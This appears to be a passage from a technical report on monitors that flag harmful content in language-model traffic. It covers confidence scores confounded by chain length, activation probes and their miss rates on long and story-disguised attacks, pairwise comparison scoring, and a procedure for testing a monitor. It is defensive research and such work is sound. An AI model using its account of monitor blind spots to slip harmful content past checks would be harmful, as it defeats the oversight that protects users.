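DeepConf measures confidence at each position in a reasoning chain as the negative mean log-probability of the 20 most likely tokens. This value is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have very negative log-probabilities. DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the chain by its lowest window average.

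*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this score on 8,000 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16 for each of 500 mathematics problems. The AUROC compares right and wrong chains for the same problem. The last row shows what remained of DeepConf's score after removing the part that chain length explains.

| Score | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
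|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

DeepConf's score added no information about correctness beyond what length provided. Mallappa attributes this to slow drift in token confidence, because the lowest point of a drifting signal tends to be lower the longer the signal runs. Within single long MATH500 chains, the lowest average confidence fell by 0.74 as the measured stretch grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the drift but keeps the values, it fell by only 0.15.

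The audit covers one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, so the true value behind the 0.486 estimate could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.61. The audit also compares chains about the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. Those differences are useful information in a review queue, which compares different messages, so length or token confidence might work better there than in the audit.

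Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network, NeuralConf, on the whole sequence of token confidence values. It consistently separated right chains from wrong ones better than the average confidence near the end of the chain did. Stretches of 64 tokens were generally more informative the closer they were to the end. Mallappa's drifting minimum can't explain that pattern, since the stretches all have the same length. Question difficulty could still explain part of it, because harder questions may produce both less confident endings and more wrong answers. That would not be a defect for a queue. A monitor's operator would need labelled chains to train such a network, however, and should check that it predicts correctness better than chain length alone.

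### Classifiers on internal activations

A probe reads activations that the monitored model computes anyway, so it needs little extra computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. A probe also gives a continuous score, and if it reads only the user's prompt, no written conclusion can push that score to an extreme. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed using probes as inexpensive first filters before language-model monitors, and OpenAI now uses them in a similar way. When the activations of its larger GPT-5.6 models suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it.

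But a probe's scores can shift when the traffic changes. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested on long ones. Most of the long prompts were computer code, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also had another model disguise attacks as stories.

| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
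|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe, highest token for each of 20 features | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.52% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

Averaging token scores across a long prompt dilutes a short attack until the probe misses it. Using the highest token score instead causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high value. Mallappa's audit found a similar effect of length, with long chains having more chances to produce a low value. The windowed probe avoids both problems and performs nearly as well as Gemini except on disguised attacks. An operator with several kinds of traffic would need to check the threshold on each.

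How well a probe ranks cases may also depend on the point at which it reads the model. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer of their ordinarily trained model, after it had reasoned and answered. The probe's AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.65 on mathematics, while a separate model that read the same answers scored 0.66 and 0.78. If the activations by then mostly reflect the conclusion, a probe that reads them before the reasoning might rank cases better, though nobody has shown this for a monitor. There is better evidence for combining a probe with another classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes picked up signals that the fine-tuned classifiers missed, and that the two together resisted attacks better than either alone.

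### Comparing borderline cases in pairs

An operator can also show the monitor two cases and ask which is more likely to be harmful. The monitor can reason as long as it likes, because its answer is a choice and not a number that can crowd near 1. The operator then turns the choices into scores, for example with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case i a strength sᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

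If one case beats another in eight of ten comparisons, the best estimate of the gap between them is ln(8/2), or about 1.39.

Pairwise comparison is practical only for cases near the threshold. Comparing every pair among 100 cases takes 4,950 comparisons, and among 10,000 cases almost 50 million. A sorting method such as merge sort needs at most 573 for 100 cases, but it relies on the monitor's answers being consistent. Graders are often inconsistent, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro was on about a quarter of SAGE's hard pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders and counting a contradiction as a tie removes the bias towards one position, but doubles the number of comparisons.

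Comparisons also don't show whether either case is harmful. To anchor the scale, the operator can include cases with known labels that fall close to the policy's threshold. Placing a new case among 20 of these, ordered by severity, takes at most five comparisons. The evidence for this method comes from graders, and small graders compared pairs badly unless they wrote an explanation first, so the method needs testing on moderation cases before anyone relies on it.

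### Testing a monitor

An operator can find out whether reasoning hurts a particular monitor, and whether a repair helps, with one set of labelled cases.

1. Collect several thousand harmless cases from real traffic and as many harmful ones as possible. With 3,000 harmless cases, a 1% limit allows 30 false alarms, and the true false positive rate at that threshold could still be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%.
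2. Score every case directly and after reasoning, with the same model and policy. Store the log-odds at full precision, so that rounding doesn't create ties. Run the reasoning version several times on some of the cases to see how often its verdict changes.
3. Count the distinct values of each score, and check whether the harmless cases that share the highest one already exceed the 1% limit.
4. Calculate the resolution of both scores with the CORP method, not with ordinary bins.
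5. Choose each threshold on half of the cases, then measure recall and the false positive rate on the other half. Read the harmless cases with the highest scores, in case their labels are wrong.
6. Put an interval around the difference in recall. Draw a new sample of the same size from the cases, with replacement, and repeat step 5 with both scores. After a thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Even with a fixed threshold, a recall of 40% measured on 200 harmful cases has an interval of about 33% to 47%.

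If reasoning lowers recall and most of the resulting scores are tied, the operator should first check how the monitor reports its score. If the scores differ but rank harmless cases highest, the operator should next check how much the results vary between runs. More samples may help if the verdicts change from run to run, but if every run gives the same false alarm, the operator needs a direct score, a probe or another model.
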